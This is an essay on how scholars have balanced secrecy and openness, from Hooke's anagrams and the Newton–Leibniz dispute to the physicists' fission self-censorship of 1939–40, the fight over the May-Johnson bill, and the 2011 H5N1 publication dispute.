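The English experimenter Robert Hooke printed several anagrams in a book in 1675, with their letters in alphabetical order. BSHM judges such anagrams nearly impossible to decipher without already knowing the answer. One, *ceiiinosssttuu*, stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), the law of springs now called Hooke's law. Another described the best shape for an arch, that of a hanging chain turned upside down. Hooke never published the solution to that anagram, so builders learned nothing from his claim.

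Other ciphers were meant to be easier to decode. In 1690 the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli asked readers of a journal to find the curve formed by a hanging cord, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz narrowed the problem to a chain that does not stretch. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens sent Leibniz his solution in a simple cipher and repeatedly asked for Leibniz's in return. He argued that they had to exchange ciphers first, because otherwise each might suspect the other of copying. Leibniz never sent a cipher, but in June 1691 the journal printed both men's solutions along with one by Bernoulli's brother Johann.

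Academies offered a simpler device, the sealed note, which the Royal Society of London began to use in 1668. A scholar deposited a description of his discovery, and the academy kept it closed until he needed it. The Académie des sciences in Paris adopted the practice too, and many of the notes in its archives remain unopened. Unlike a scholar who sent out an anagram, one who deposited a sealed note was not expected to explain it eventually, so he could protect his claim indefinitely while keeping the discovery secret.

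Biagioli interprets these scholars' secrecy as protection against the risks of publication, rather than as a professional belief in secrecy or an attempt to make money from what they knew. A printer, an editor or a correspondent might leak a finding or steal it before the author had established his claim. Even an anagram was risky, because sending it to more people produced more witnesses but also made it more likely that somebody would solve it. If Biagioli is right, concealment before publication is poor evidence that a scholar opposed openness. Many of these men wanted to make their discoveries public, as long as they got credit for them.

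### A journal with dates

The *Philosophical Transactions*, which Henry Oldenburg founded in March 1665, gave scholars a less awkward way to protect their claims to discoveries. Oldenburg was secretary of the Royal Society and corresponded with scholars across Europe. Each month he published extracts from their letters and reports of experiments, often with the date of the letter. The Society also kept a register, and Oldenburg had assured the chemist Robert Boyle in 1664 that it recorded when anyone first mentioned an observation or experiment.

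Dating communications made it less risky for scholars to share their discoveries. Before, a scholar who explained a discovery in a letter had to trust the recipient to be honest. Now a third party held a dated record of it, and soon afterwards hundreds of people could read a printed account. Publishing began to protect a scholar's claim better than secrecy did. The priority rule rests on this exchange of disclosure for credit.

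The protection depended on trust in Oldenburg, and not everyone trusted him. In January 1675 Huygens sent him an anagram describing a watch regulated by a spring. Oldenburg replied that their friends in London were eager to see the invention at work, and Huygens sent a description three weeks after the anagram. A French journal published an account of the watch that same month. Hooke insisted that he had invented such a watch years earlier and accused Oldenburg of passing on his secrets. He had come to distrust the Society's register, so he put his anagrams in a book of his own.

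### Newton, Leibniz and the cost of waiting

Isaac Newton worked out the main ideas of the calculus, which he called the method of fluxions, in 1665 and 1666. He showed manuscripts to a few people but did not publish. In 1676, after learning that Leibniz was interested in related problems, he wrote a long letter for Oldenburg to forward. He included an anagram of a Latin sentence, which Biagioli quotes. In that sentence, Newton claimed he could get from an equation between changing quantities to their rates of change, or "fluxions", and back again. He didn't explain how, so Leibniz could have learned almost nothing from the sentence even if he had unscrambled it.

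Leibniz developed his own version of calculus and published it in 1684. Newton published no full account of his until 1704. By then one of Newton's admirers had suggested in print that Leibniz had borrowed the idea, and another soon accused him more directly. Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society in 1711. Newton, its president, secretly wrote most of the report, which found in his favour, and then reviewed it anonymously in the *Philosophical Transactions*. Historians now generally agree that the two men discovered calculus independently, Newton first.

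Newton's silence led to years of bitterness between him and Leibniz, and it also lost him followers. Jacob and Johann Bernoulli taught themselves Leibniz's calculus in the late 1680s by applying it to problems in mechanics, and Leibniz was proud to think that it had helped Johann solve the problem of the hanging chain. Newton could hardly recruit such followers for a method he had not explained. British mathematicians later stayed loyal to his notation for about a century and lost touch with much of the work on the Continent.

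Newton could have published in a dated journal but chose not to, so the protection Oldenburg offered cannot by itself explain why other scholars published. They also needed a reason to want their work known.

### Why patrons might have wanted openness

David looks for that reason in the interests of scholars' patrons. Kings and nobles supported scholars partly for help with practical matters such as warfare and land reclamation. They also wanted what David calls "ornamental" benefits, because a famous astronomer made a court look magnificent and strengthened its ruler's claim to authority. A ruler who pays for a better cannon would like to keep it from his enemies, but one who pays for prestige needs other courts to hear about the discoveries he has sponsored.

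Rulers had sought prestige for centuries, so David explains the timing of openness by a newer development, the growing use of mathematics. During the sixteenth century, scholars who studied nature relied increasingly on algebra and geometry that few nobles could follow. A duke could form his own opinion of a painter, but he could not easily tell a brilliant mathematician from a fraud. Economists call this asymmetric information, meaning that one side of a bargain knows more than the other about what is on offer. Choosing the wrong scholar could embarrass the duke, or endanger him if the scholar turned out to be a heretic.

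The duke could solve his problem by relying on other mathematicians' opinions. But they could judge a colleague's work only if they could see it, so an ambitious scholar had to circulate his results in letters, print them, demonstrate them or enter public contests. David argues that scholars organized much of this themselves because they needed credible testimonials. On his theory, disclosure was at first a way for experts to reassure employers who could not assess them.

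Competition between courts gave these scholars some bargaining power. Many of them served several patrons, because a single patron rarely paid enough or lasted long enough to depend on. Economists call this "common agency", in which several principals (the patrons) compete for the effort of one agent (the scholar). Patrons had little reason to pay heavily for exclusive service, since each knew that the scholar might use the money to please someone else. The scholar therefore did best by building a wide reputation.

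The terms also depended on what the patrons were buying. Suppose that a mathematician can earn 40 ducats a year by teaching, and that his fame is worth 200 a year to one duke and 180 to another. If the first duke is the only patron available, he need offer only a little more than 40. If the dukes compete for the prestige of employing him, the first may have to offer about 180. But if the mathematician designs a pump that either duke can copy, each would prefer to let the other pay for it. (These figures are invented, and David's patrons often shared a scholar rather than bidding for sole possession of him.)

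*The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (David, 2008) argues that prestige made a scholar's services to different patrons "substitutes", because a discovery that glorified one court could not glorify its rival equally. David relies on an economic model by Lars Stole, in which agents (here, scholars) usually do better when their services are substitutes than when one principal's (patron's) support benefits the others. Europe had many rival courts because feudalism had left political power divided, and scholars could seek another patron if theirs treated them badly. David adds that better terms attracted people to the new disciplines and helped them win control over their own research. The academies of London and Paris, founded in the 1660s, then gave these practices official support.

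David contrasts Europe with imperial China, which had plenty of intellectual talent but a single centre of power, and did not develop open science. The comparison suggests that rivalry between Europe's courts made the difference, but it cannot show this because China differed from Europe in many other ways.

### How well the theory fits

Galileo is the best case for David's theory. He named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, and urged Grand Duke Cosimo II to give telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the "Medicean stars". But he was much less generous to astronomers. Kepler, who had endorsed his discoveries in print, had to borrow a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Biagioli has argued that Galileo was trying to keep his lead over other observers. A patron who wants prestige needs the world to know what his client has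 discovered, but does not need others to know how to make the next discovery. David's theory therefore explains the publication of results better than the sharing of methods, which also earns the least credit.

The contest of 1535 raises a similar difficulty. Tartaglia proved his ability by solving problems and kept the rule secret for years afterwards. Judges could compare two mathematicians by their answers alone, so patrons who relied on expert opinion did not always need scholars to explain their work. Contests fit David's account as a way of building a reputation, but they are weak support for the claim that reputation required full disclosure.

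Long's research challenges the theory's emphasis on mathematics. She found that authors wrote openly about the practical arts in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Georgius Agricola's *De re metallica* (1556), for example, explained mining and metallurgy in detail and criticized alchemists for their obscurity. A prince could tell whether a mine was productive without understanding mathematics. According to Long, artisans and engineers often wrote to attract patrons, so her evidence supports the link between patronage and openness but casts doubt on David's explanation for it. She also warns that some authors praised openness more than they practised it.

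Vermeir and Margócsy object to treating secrets simply as property that people guard for profit, because secrets also create relationships. The alchemist George Starkey told Boyle things that he kept from other alchemists, which showed that he trusted Boyle and valued his patronage. Oldenburg himself once sent a secret to his friend Samuel Hartlib with instructions to tell only Boyle, who would surely tell only his sister. On this view, a secret can bring a patron as much prestige as a publication. A prince might impress his rivals by letting them know that his alchemist had a marvellous process, without revealing what it was. This is a serious problem for David, since the desire for prestige could have favoured displays of secrecy just as well as openness. David would presumably reply that courts could not tell good alchemists from bad ones either, and that alchemists who never showed their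 work to critics had no reliable way to reassure the courts.

The economist Kenneth Arrow was more favourable to David's thesis, calling it "amply documented" in a published comment quoted in *market for science* (2008). He emphasized the underlying practical problem that research and publication cost money, while spreading scientific information usually earns none. Somebody had to pay, and patrons did so for display as well as for useful inventions.

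Some scientists did not need a patron. A reader responding to Klein's *Historical Origins of "Open Science"* (2008), a blog post on David's essay, complained that David and Arrow neglected scientists who paid for their own work, such as Boyle and Newton. Newton is a doubtful example because he drew a professor's salary, but Boyle was the son of one of the richest men in Ireland. The reader suggested that such men shared results to impress one another and get useful ideas in return. That would still be self-interest, but it would not depend on patrons being unable to judge mathematics.

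Boyle may have had a stronger commitment to openness than this suggests. His first publication, in 1655, was an essay urging people to share medical secrets freely, partly as a duty of Christian charity. He published it anonymously, so it could bring him neither money nor much credit. Yet he kept alchemical secrets all his life. In 1676 he printed a paper on an unusual kind of mercury, signed with his initials reversed. Newton wrote to Oldenburg that he hoped Boyle would say no more, in case the process led to something harmful. Both men belonged to the Royal Society and contributed to its journal, but they thought some knowledge should stay private.

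### What a beginning in patronage implies

David argues that natural philosophers did not become open simply because they adopted the experimental method, and the secrecy of company scientists who use the same methods supports him. Scientists moved into institutions that other scholars had already built. David cites evidence that at least 700 of the roughly 2,500 learned societies founded in Europe between 1500 and 1800 date from the sixteenth century, and that most of these had little to do with science.

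If openness began with patronage, scholars were probably less open when their patrons wanted something else. Vermeir and Margócsy note that the Spanish crown paid for maps and knowledge of the Americas and kept much of it secret to protect its trade monopoly. Spain's royal cosmographers were capable scholars, but their employer wanted an advantage over rivals more than public praise. The interest reading would predict this secrecy, although men in royal service may have had little choice.

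Scientists today may value openness for its own sake, even though their predecessors practised it for pay. A child who first tells the truth to avoid punishment may grow into an adult who would lose a job rather than lie. Since princely patronage ended, generations of scientists have learned openness from teachers who presented it as a duty. To dismiss their conviction because of its origin, rather than assess the reasons and conduct that now support it, is to commit the genetic fallacy. Likewise, if Boyle published out of charity in 1655, that would not tell us why a chemist publishes in 2026.

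David infers from the history that the institutions of open science are fragile, but he says much less about the beliefs of the people in them. He calls open science partly "fortuitous" and warns that careless reforms could damage it beyond its ability to repair itself. David (2014), in *The Republic of Open Science*, still holds that it is less able to sustain itself than commercial research. But he reports that when policies in the late twentieth century threatened access to data and findings, academic researchers built their own tools and routines to keep them open before funding agencies required it. Some of these researchers surely wanted the data for their own work, but they still made the effort to defend open science when no patron was paying them to.

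## How nuclear physicists concealed fission and then campaigned against secrecy

In 1940 American physicists agreed to keep new findings about nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, out of their journals. Five years later many of them campaigned in Washington against secrecy. Among the leaders was Leo Szilard, who had tried hardest to keep the fission findings unpublished. The physicists' circumstances had changed a great deal in the meantime, but they had not acquired new values, so the two episodes help show what their openness depended on.

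### Szilard's appeal for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933. He realized that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each could strike another atom, and the resulting chain reaction might release enormous energy. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also found scientific secrecy alien and suspected from the patent that he wanted to make money.

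The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the danger much more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, took his concern to Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, who had just left Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen. Fermi later recalled, as quoted by the Danish Peace Academy, that Szilard "proceeded to startle physicists" by telling them they had a duty to keep quiet.

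On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He explained the danger and said he would send a cable if the New York physicists agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. The French now knew they had a competitor and had no reason to think he would hold back. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

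Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

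At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a more detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish priority, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan resembled the sealed notes of the early academies, except that trusted colleagues could read the contents. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but agreed to go along with it. Szilard now mainly needed the French to agree.

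### Why Joliot refused

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. According to Weart, who drew on the group's later recollections, Joliot and his colleagues also had practical reasons to refuse. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French would lose credit, and with it their best chance of raising money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A news agency had also just reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had announced the French result, which made the Americans look unable to keep a secret.

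The French cabled in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard asked again, and Joliot replied that he favored publishing. The Columbia physicists then gave up and released their own papers.

Joliot's refusal fits both readings of openness, because he had reasons of both principle and interest to refuse. The plan's guarantee of priority was not enough for him. A dated manuscript would have proved that he made a discovery first, but it would not have impressed a funder who could not read it, and it would have been of little use if a rival broke the agreement. To agree, he would have needed to trust the others to keep silent too. Weart thinks he might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to him about it. Fermi had written to him, but only about his research.

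On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Weart concludes that publication set off the official programmes in both countries and perhaps influenced the Soviet one. Szilard had hoped to prevent this, though those governments would probably have taken an interest before long anyway.

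### Why the silence of 1940 held

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most of their American colleagues kept publishing. The American government showed little interest in stopping them, and as late as April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard first asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor was feasible, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Szilard wrote to the official responsible for uranium research that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should not be asked for such a sacrifice without compensation, and he suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries.

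Fermi and Anderson had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a figure that anyone designing a reactor needed. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep it secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", by Szilard's account. He agreed only when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a material they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

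Fermi's anger is some evidence that he believed in openness for its own sake. In March 1939 he had a rival in Paris who might take the credit if he did not publish. By the spring of 1940 the French had stopped publishing, so he risked losing less credit by staying silent, yet he objected at least as strongly. However, the only account of the argument is the recollection of Szilard, his opponent in it.

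In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made a new element from uranium. They had not noticed that their work had any bearing on weapons, but others did, and people as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a way to prevent such mistakes. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

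Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation. The arrangement still held that winter, when the Berkeley researchers who discovered plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*. The details did not appear until after the war (Inference, 2021).

The war explains much of Breit's success. He was writing as the French army collapsed, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". But Breit's scheme also avoided the weakness that had worried Joliot. Breit recruited the editors, who could keep competitors' papers out of print, so an author did not have to trust competitors to stay silent. He also had the Academy's backing, which Szilard lacked, and he needed only American journals,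 since the British and French had already stopped publishing on fission. These conditions all changed within about fifteen months, so we cannot tell how well the scheme would have worked in peacetime. Both attempts offered to protect priority, so that offer alone cannot explain their different results.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Many of these physicists then accepted much stricter secrecy in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. On 3 October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which seemed likely to make that secrecy permanent. The bill would have created a part-time commission of nine members with "plenary supervision and control" over research on nuclear fission. Its full-time administrator and deputy could both have been military officers.

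Thorfin Hogness, a chemist and former division director in the project's Chicago laboratory, set out the penalties in an article that autumn, which the University of Chicago Magazine has republished. Anyone who broke a security regulation, even by accident, would face a fine of up to $500 or thirty days in prison. A wilful or grossly negligent breach could bring a fine of $100,000 and ten years in prison. Drueding (*The Natural Business of a Scientist*, 2004) adds that the maximum for disclosure intended to endanger the United States was $300,000 and thirty years in prison. Hogness asked whether scientists could lecture, train students or talk to each other about their work under such a law.

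The House committee held one day of hearings, dominated by the bill's supporters, and added a second after Szilard and other scientists protested. Szilard and Anderson, who had both withheld their own papers in 1940, testified on the second day. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they said the bill would keep young scientists out of the field.

Fermi had moved in the opposite direction. He joined Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, in a telegram endorsing the bill. Drueding attributes this to senior scientists' trust in the officials they had advised during the war. Anderson wrote that his confidence in the three physicists "is shaken", and he supposed that someone had duped them. Oppenheimer admitted to a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill. He wanted some law passed quickly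 so that physicists could get back to work. Fermi's signature therefore shows that he was willing to accept a good deal of secrecy, but not that he had come to favour it.

By the end of October, representatives of the main project laboratories had met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon grew into the Federation of American Scientists. The newspaper article *Atomic Power* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1945) reported that more than 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers who had produced the bomb were members. That figure may have come from the federation itself, but the movement clearly had wide support among junior scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older.

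*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the laboratories sent scientists to meet senators three times a week, and to wine and dine any politician who might help. The scientists wanted civilian control of atomic energy, freedom from damaging secrecy rules and international control of atomic weapons. They used the slogan "No secret; no defense; world control!" Groups as different as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, supported them. President Truman withdrew his backing for the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that favoured civilian control and the spread of scientific information.

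### The no-secret argument

"No secret" was shorthand for an argument with several steps. The scientists set it out in statements to the press and in *One World or None* (1946), a book of essays by Albert Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and others that sold 100,000 copies. Taken together, their main claims were these:

- The most valuable piece of information was that a bomb could be built, and Hiroshima had given that away.
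- Foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, much of which they had discovered themselves. The Smyth report, a technical history that the government published days after the bombings, had shown roughly which way to go from there.
- Other countries had scientists able to work out the rest.
- What still held those countries back was a lack of industrial plant and technical experience, and keeping physics secret would not prolong it.
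- Secrecy would slow American science, which depended on free discussion, and would frighten other countries into an arms race.

In October 1945, a group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago argued that trained people could follow the Smyth report and, as Time quoted them, "step by step, discover what we have discovered". They estimated that other countries should be able to produce bombs in two to five years. Truman had accepted part of this argument by then, telling Congress that the essential theory was already widely known. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe argued in *One World or None* that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years. Time summarized their chapter as saying that nobody would need to steal the secrets, because there was no essential secret.

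Hogness explained the industrial step most fully. He thought the United States could share all its basic science without speeding up another country's first bomb by a day, because that country would still have to wait for its factories to be built. He was willing to keep some purely military details secret. The slogan was therefore broader than his argument, which covered physics but left much of the engineering secret.

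The steps don't all support the same policy. If industrial experience was the real obstacle, secrecy about industrial methods might gain valuable time, even if secrecy about physics was useless. The campaigners could reply that a few years' delay was not worth the damage to American research and to relations with other countries. But that is a judgement about whether secrecy would do more harm than good, which is a more modest claim than that there was nothing to hide.

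The carbon measurement of 1940 also counts against the assumption that competent rivals will soon find the same facts. Competent German physicists tried to measure the right quantity but got the wrong value. Rivals will often correct such errors eventually, but in a war secrecy may only need to delay them.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares the test with Americans' earlier predictions. The table gives some of these predictions, along with the Chicago statement and a forecast, taken from Time's review of *One World or None*, by the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union.

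| Who predicted | When | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago | October 1945 | 2 to 5 years | 1947–50 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 |
| Langmuir | 1946 | perhaps 3 years | 1949 |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | about 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | 1948 | at least 4 years | 1952 or later |
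| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | probably about 5 years | mid-1953 |

The campaigners did well by this measure. Even those who overestimated the wait were much closer than Groves, who knew more about the project than anyone, though he had given shorter ranges earlier that autumn. A government report of March 1946, excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was less definite. It said the monopoly could not last but predicted that the situation would change profoundly over "five to twenty years".

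Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves emphasized, such as damaged industry and a shortage of uranium, were what slowed the Soviet project most. Groves knew that an organization he ran had secretly cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But he did not allow for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb before everything else. The physicists judged correctly that Soviet scientists could handle the physics, but they underrated the industrial difficulties. Their predicted date was close partly because Stalin overcame those difficulties.

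Espionage makes the test even harder to interpret. The Soviets had several well-placed agents in the Manhattan Project, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in *Government Secrecy and Censorship* that spies conveyed "many essential details" of the bomb's development. According to the no-secret argument, Soviet scientists would find these details for themselves. They may well have been able to, but because spies supplied many of them, the date of the test doesn't show how long independent discovery would have taken.

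It does support a more practical version of the argument. The project's secrecy had failed even in wartime, under military guard, and a policy that relied on keeping the monopoly for twenty years would have been a mistake whether the Soviets stole the secrets or worked them out themselves. The estimates also served the purposes of the people who made them. Gordin observes that the Air Force expected a Soviet bomb early and the Navy expected it late, and each forecast supported that service's own importance. The campaigners likewise needed the monopoly to be short, because that made international control urgent.

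### The Philadelphia Story

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to show that there was no secret to the atomic bomb. The five young faculty members and four graduate students had spent the war on radar and had never had access to the Manhattan Project. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars on how the bomb worked, using only the Smyth report and other published literature. None was an expert on the subject, which was the point of the exercise. They turned their notes into a book, and their head of department wrote in its introduction that it contained nothing that a physicist of any nationality "could not already know".

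Their publisher's readers warned that the War Department might consider parts of the manuscript secret. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to let the department see it. Its reviewers found a bomb design idea in one chapter that was still classified. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, advised the government to make no comment, because the authors would learn from an objection which of their guesses were right. An official who visited Philadelphia accused them of having seen secret reports and asked how else they could have known a certain technical term, and William Stephens, who led the group, replied that it was in Webster's dictionary.

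Groves insisted that the authors remove the section on bomb design from their book. If they refused, the War Department would tell their publisher that it objected to the book. They gave way but asked Groves for a letter confirming that nobody suspected them of anything improper, which he declined to write.

The affair continued after the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army in January 1947. That month a naval officer who had helped to arm the Hiroshima bomb learned of the book over drinks with members of the Pennsylvania department. He suspected that they had tested their guesses in conversation with former Los Alamos physicists, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Officials wanted every copy of the original manuscript back, but between 30 and 40 were in circulation and the publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens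 write the names from memory, but Stephens was reluctant to do so without knowing what would happen to the people he named.

The book came out in late 1948 without the disputed section, and hardly anyone noticed. Coauthor Robert Vought soon had to explain his part in it at a security hearing.

The manuscript partly supported the no-secret argument. Outsiders had reached a classified idea within months, unless the naval officer's suspicion was correct. But they did not know they had done so until officials reacted, and they could not have built anything from it. A government starting a weapons programme would still have had to find out by experiment which of its physicists' ideas worked.

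The authors were under no legal obligation when they agreed to the cut in July 1946, and they believed that the censors had no authority over them. Yet they gave up the most original part of a book they had written as a protest against secrecy. They may have thought the rest was worth saving, or have worried about their careers. Wellerstein reads the story as a lesson in their impotence in the face of state power. His reading is convincing, although the state had to use little of that power to get the cut.

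### Civilian control and "restricted data"

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave control of atomic energy to a commission of five civilians, as the scientists had wanted. The scientists were much less successful on secrecy. A spy scandal in February had led Congress to tighten the McMahon bill, and the final act created a new legal category called "restricted data", with a maximum penalty of death for misuse. The category covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power, unless the government had explicitly declassified them.

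The definition did not depend on who had produced the data, and many people at the time thought it covered a weapon design worked out by a private citizen. On that reading, the Pennsylvania manuscript would have been secret as soon as it was written. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing nuclear discoveries. They did get language in favour of spreading scientific information, and they avoided a commission that military officers might have run. But the act was a defeat compared with the period before 1940, when physicists had published whatever they liked about fission.

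The commission never settled what to do about private speculation, and for three decades few people challenged it. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an activist's account of the hydrogen bomb. The appeal judges seemed to doubt that something derived from public information could be a secret. The government dropped the case before they ruled, so the courts never decided whether the broadest reading of the act was lawful.

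### Principle, careers and the arms race

The campaigners had good professional reasons to oppose the May-Johnson bill, which would have made ordinary scientific conversation risky and publication uncertain. Younger scientists had the most to lose because they had yet to make their reputations. Drueding finds that opposition was strongest in the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, where the army had kept researchers from discussing their work even with colleagues. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had insisted that cleared scientists be free to talk to one another, people were more willing to accept his assurances about the bill. The difference suggests that the experience of secrecy turned scientists against it, though loyalty to Oppenheimer must also have mattered.

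But self-interest only partly explains their demands. The bill directed the commission to interfere as little as possible with research at universities and other non-profit institutions, and Oppenheimer proposed an amendment to protect scientific work from delay. Scientists who cared only about their own freedom might have concentrated on strengthening these provisions. According to Drueding, the campaigners were most alarmed that the bill made no allowance for international control of atomic energy. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

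Many scientists feared an arms race before any bill threatened their careers. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck urged the government to consider not using the bomb or even demonstrating it. They argued that the only real secret was that it worked, and that other governments would join a race "only reluctantly" while they were unsure of this. Scientists later made the same claim central to their argument that there was no secret left to keep, because Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked. Szilard's reversal also makes sense given how circumstances had changed. In 1939 he wanted to keep a bomb from Hitler, and only a few laboratories had the relevant facts. By 1945 he wanted to prevent an arms race that he thought secrecy would provoke.

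He and his colleagues may have been too hopeful about what openness could do. Hogness believed that releasing basic science would be a first gesture of good will towards other nations. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) concedes that no contributor to the book foresaw the Cold War. Releasing basic nuclear physics probably would not have reassured Stalin, whose spies were already giving him more than that.

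The campaigners usually defended openness for its effects. Hogness wrote that the scientist's demand for freedom arises "out of practical necessity". Some also appealed to democracy, arguing that voters could not judge a policy if the facts behind it were secret. In 1939 and 1940, Fermi came closer than most of them to treating publication as a duty in itself, but he gave way both times when colleagues asked him to.

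Some scientists later suffered for speaking out. From 1947, those who had been active in the movement had increasing trouble getting the security clearances they needed for their work. Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon's Senate committee, spent years under suspicion of associating with spies, although nobody ever found him guilty of anything. The campaigners could hardly have predicted this in the autumn of 1945, so it doesn't show that they knowingly accepted such consequences for the sake of openness.

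## How biologists have responded to results judged dangerous

Biologists who fear that their research could do harm can decide not to run an experiment, or they can run it and withhold the result. Only withholding conflicts with the openness norm, which applies to findings that already exist. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The moratorium delayed experiments, but the scientists hid no results and discussed their fears in public.

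In the influenza dispute of 2011, the experiments were already finished, and scientists argued about whether to publish them.

### A request to leave out the methods

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (Swazo, 2013). The virus had not spread steadily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each led a team that altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human influenza. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams. Fouchier announced his result at a conference, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists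 and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts formed in 2004, to review both papers. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against full publication, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. They recommended printing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government relayed this nonbinding advice to the journals. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that board members and others involved called the recommendation a first.

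The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, thought a terrorist was unlikely to use the virus, but he also thought an H5N1 pandemic would be impossible to contain. The board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials, but nobody had a workable system for telling only those people.

### The replies and the research pause

The researchers seemed to give in at first. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer (2011) relayed a report that they had decided to cut the contested passages. But Fouchier also argued that the press had exaggerated the danger. He said the altered virus spread less readily than pandemic influenza and had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

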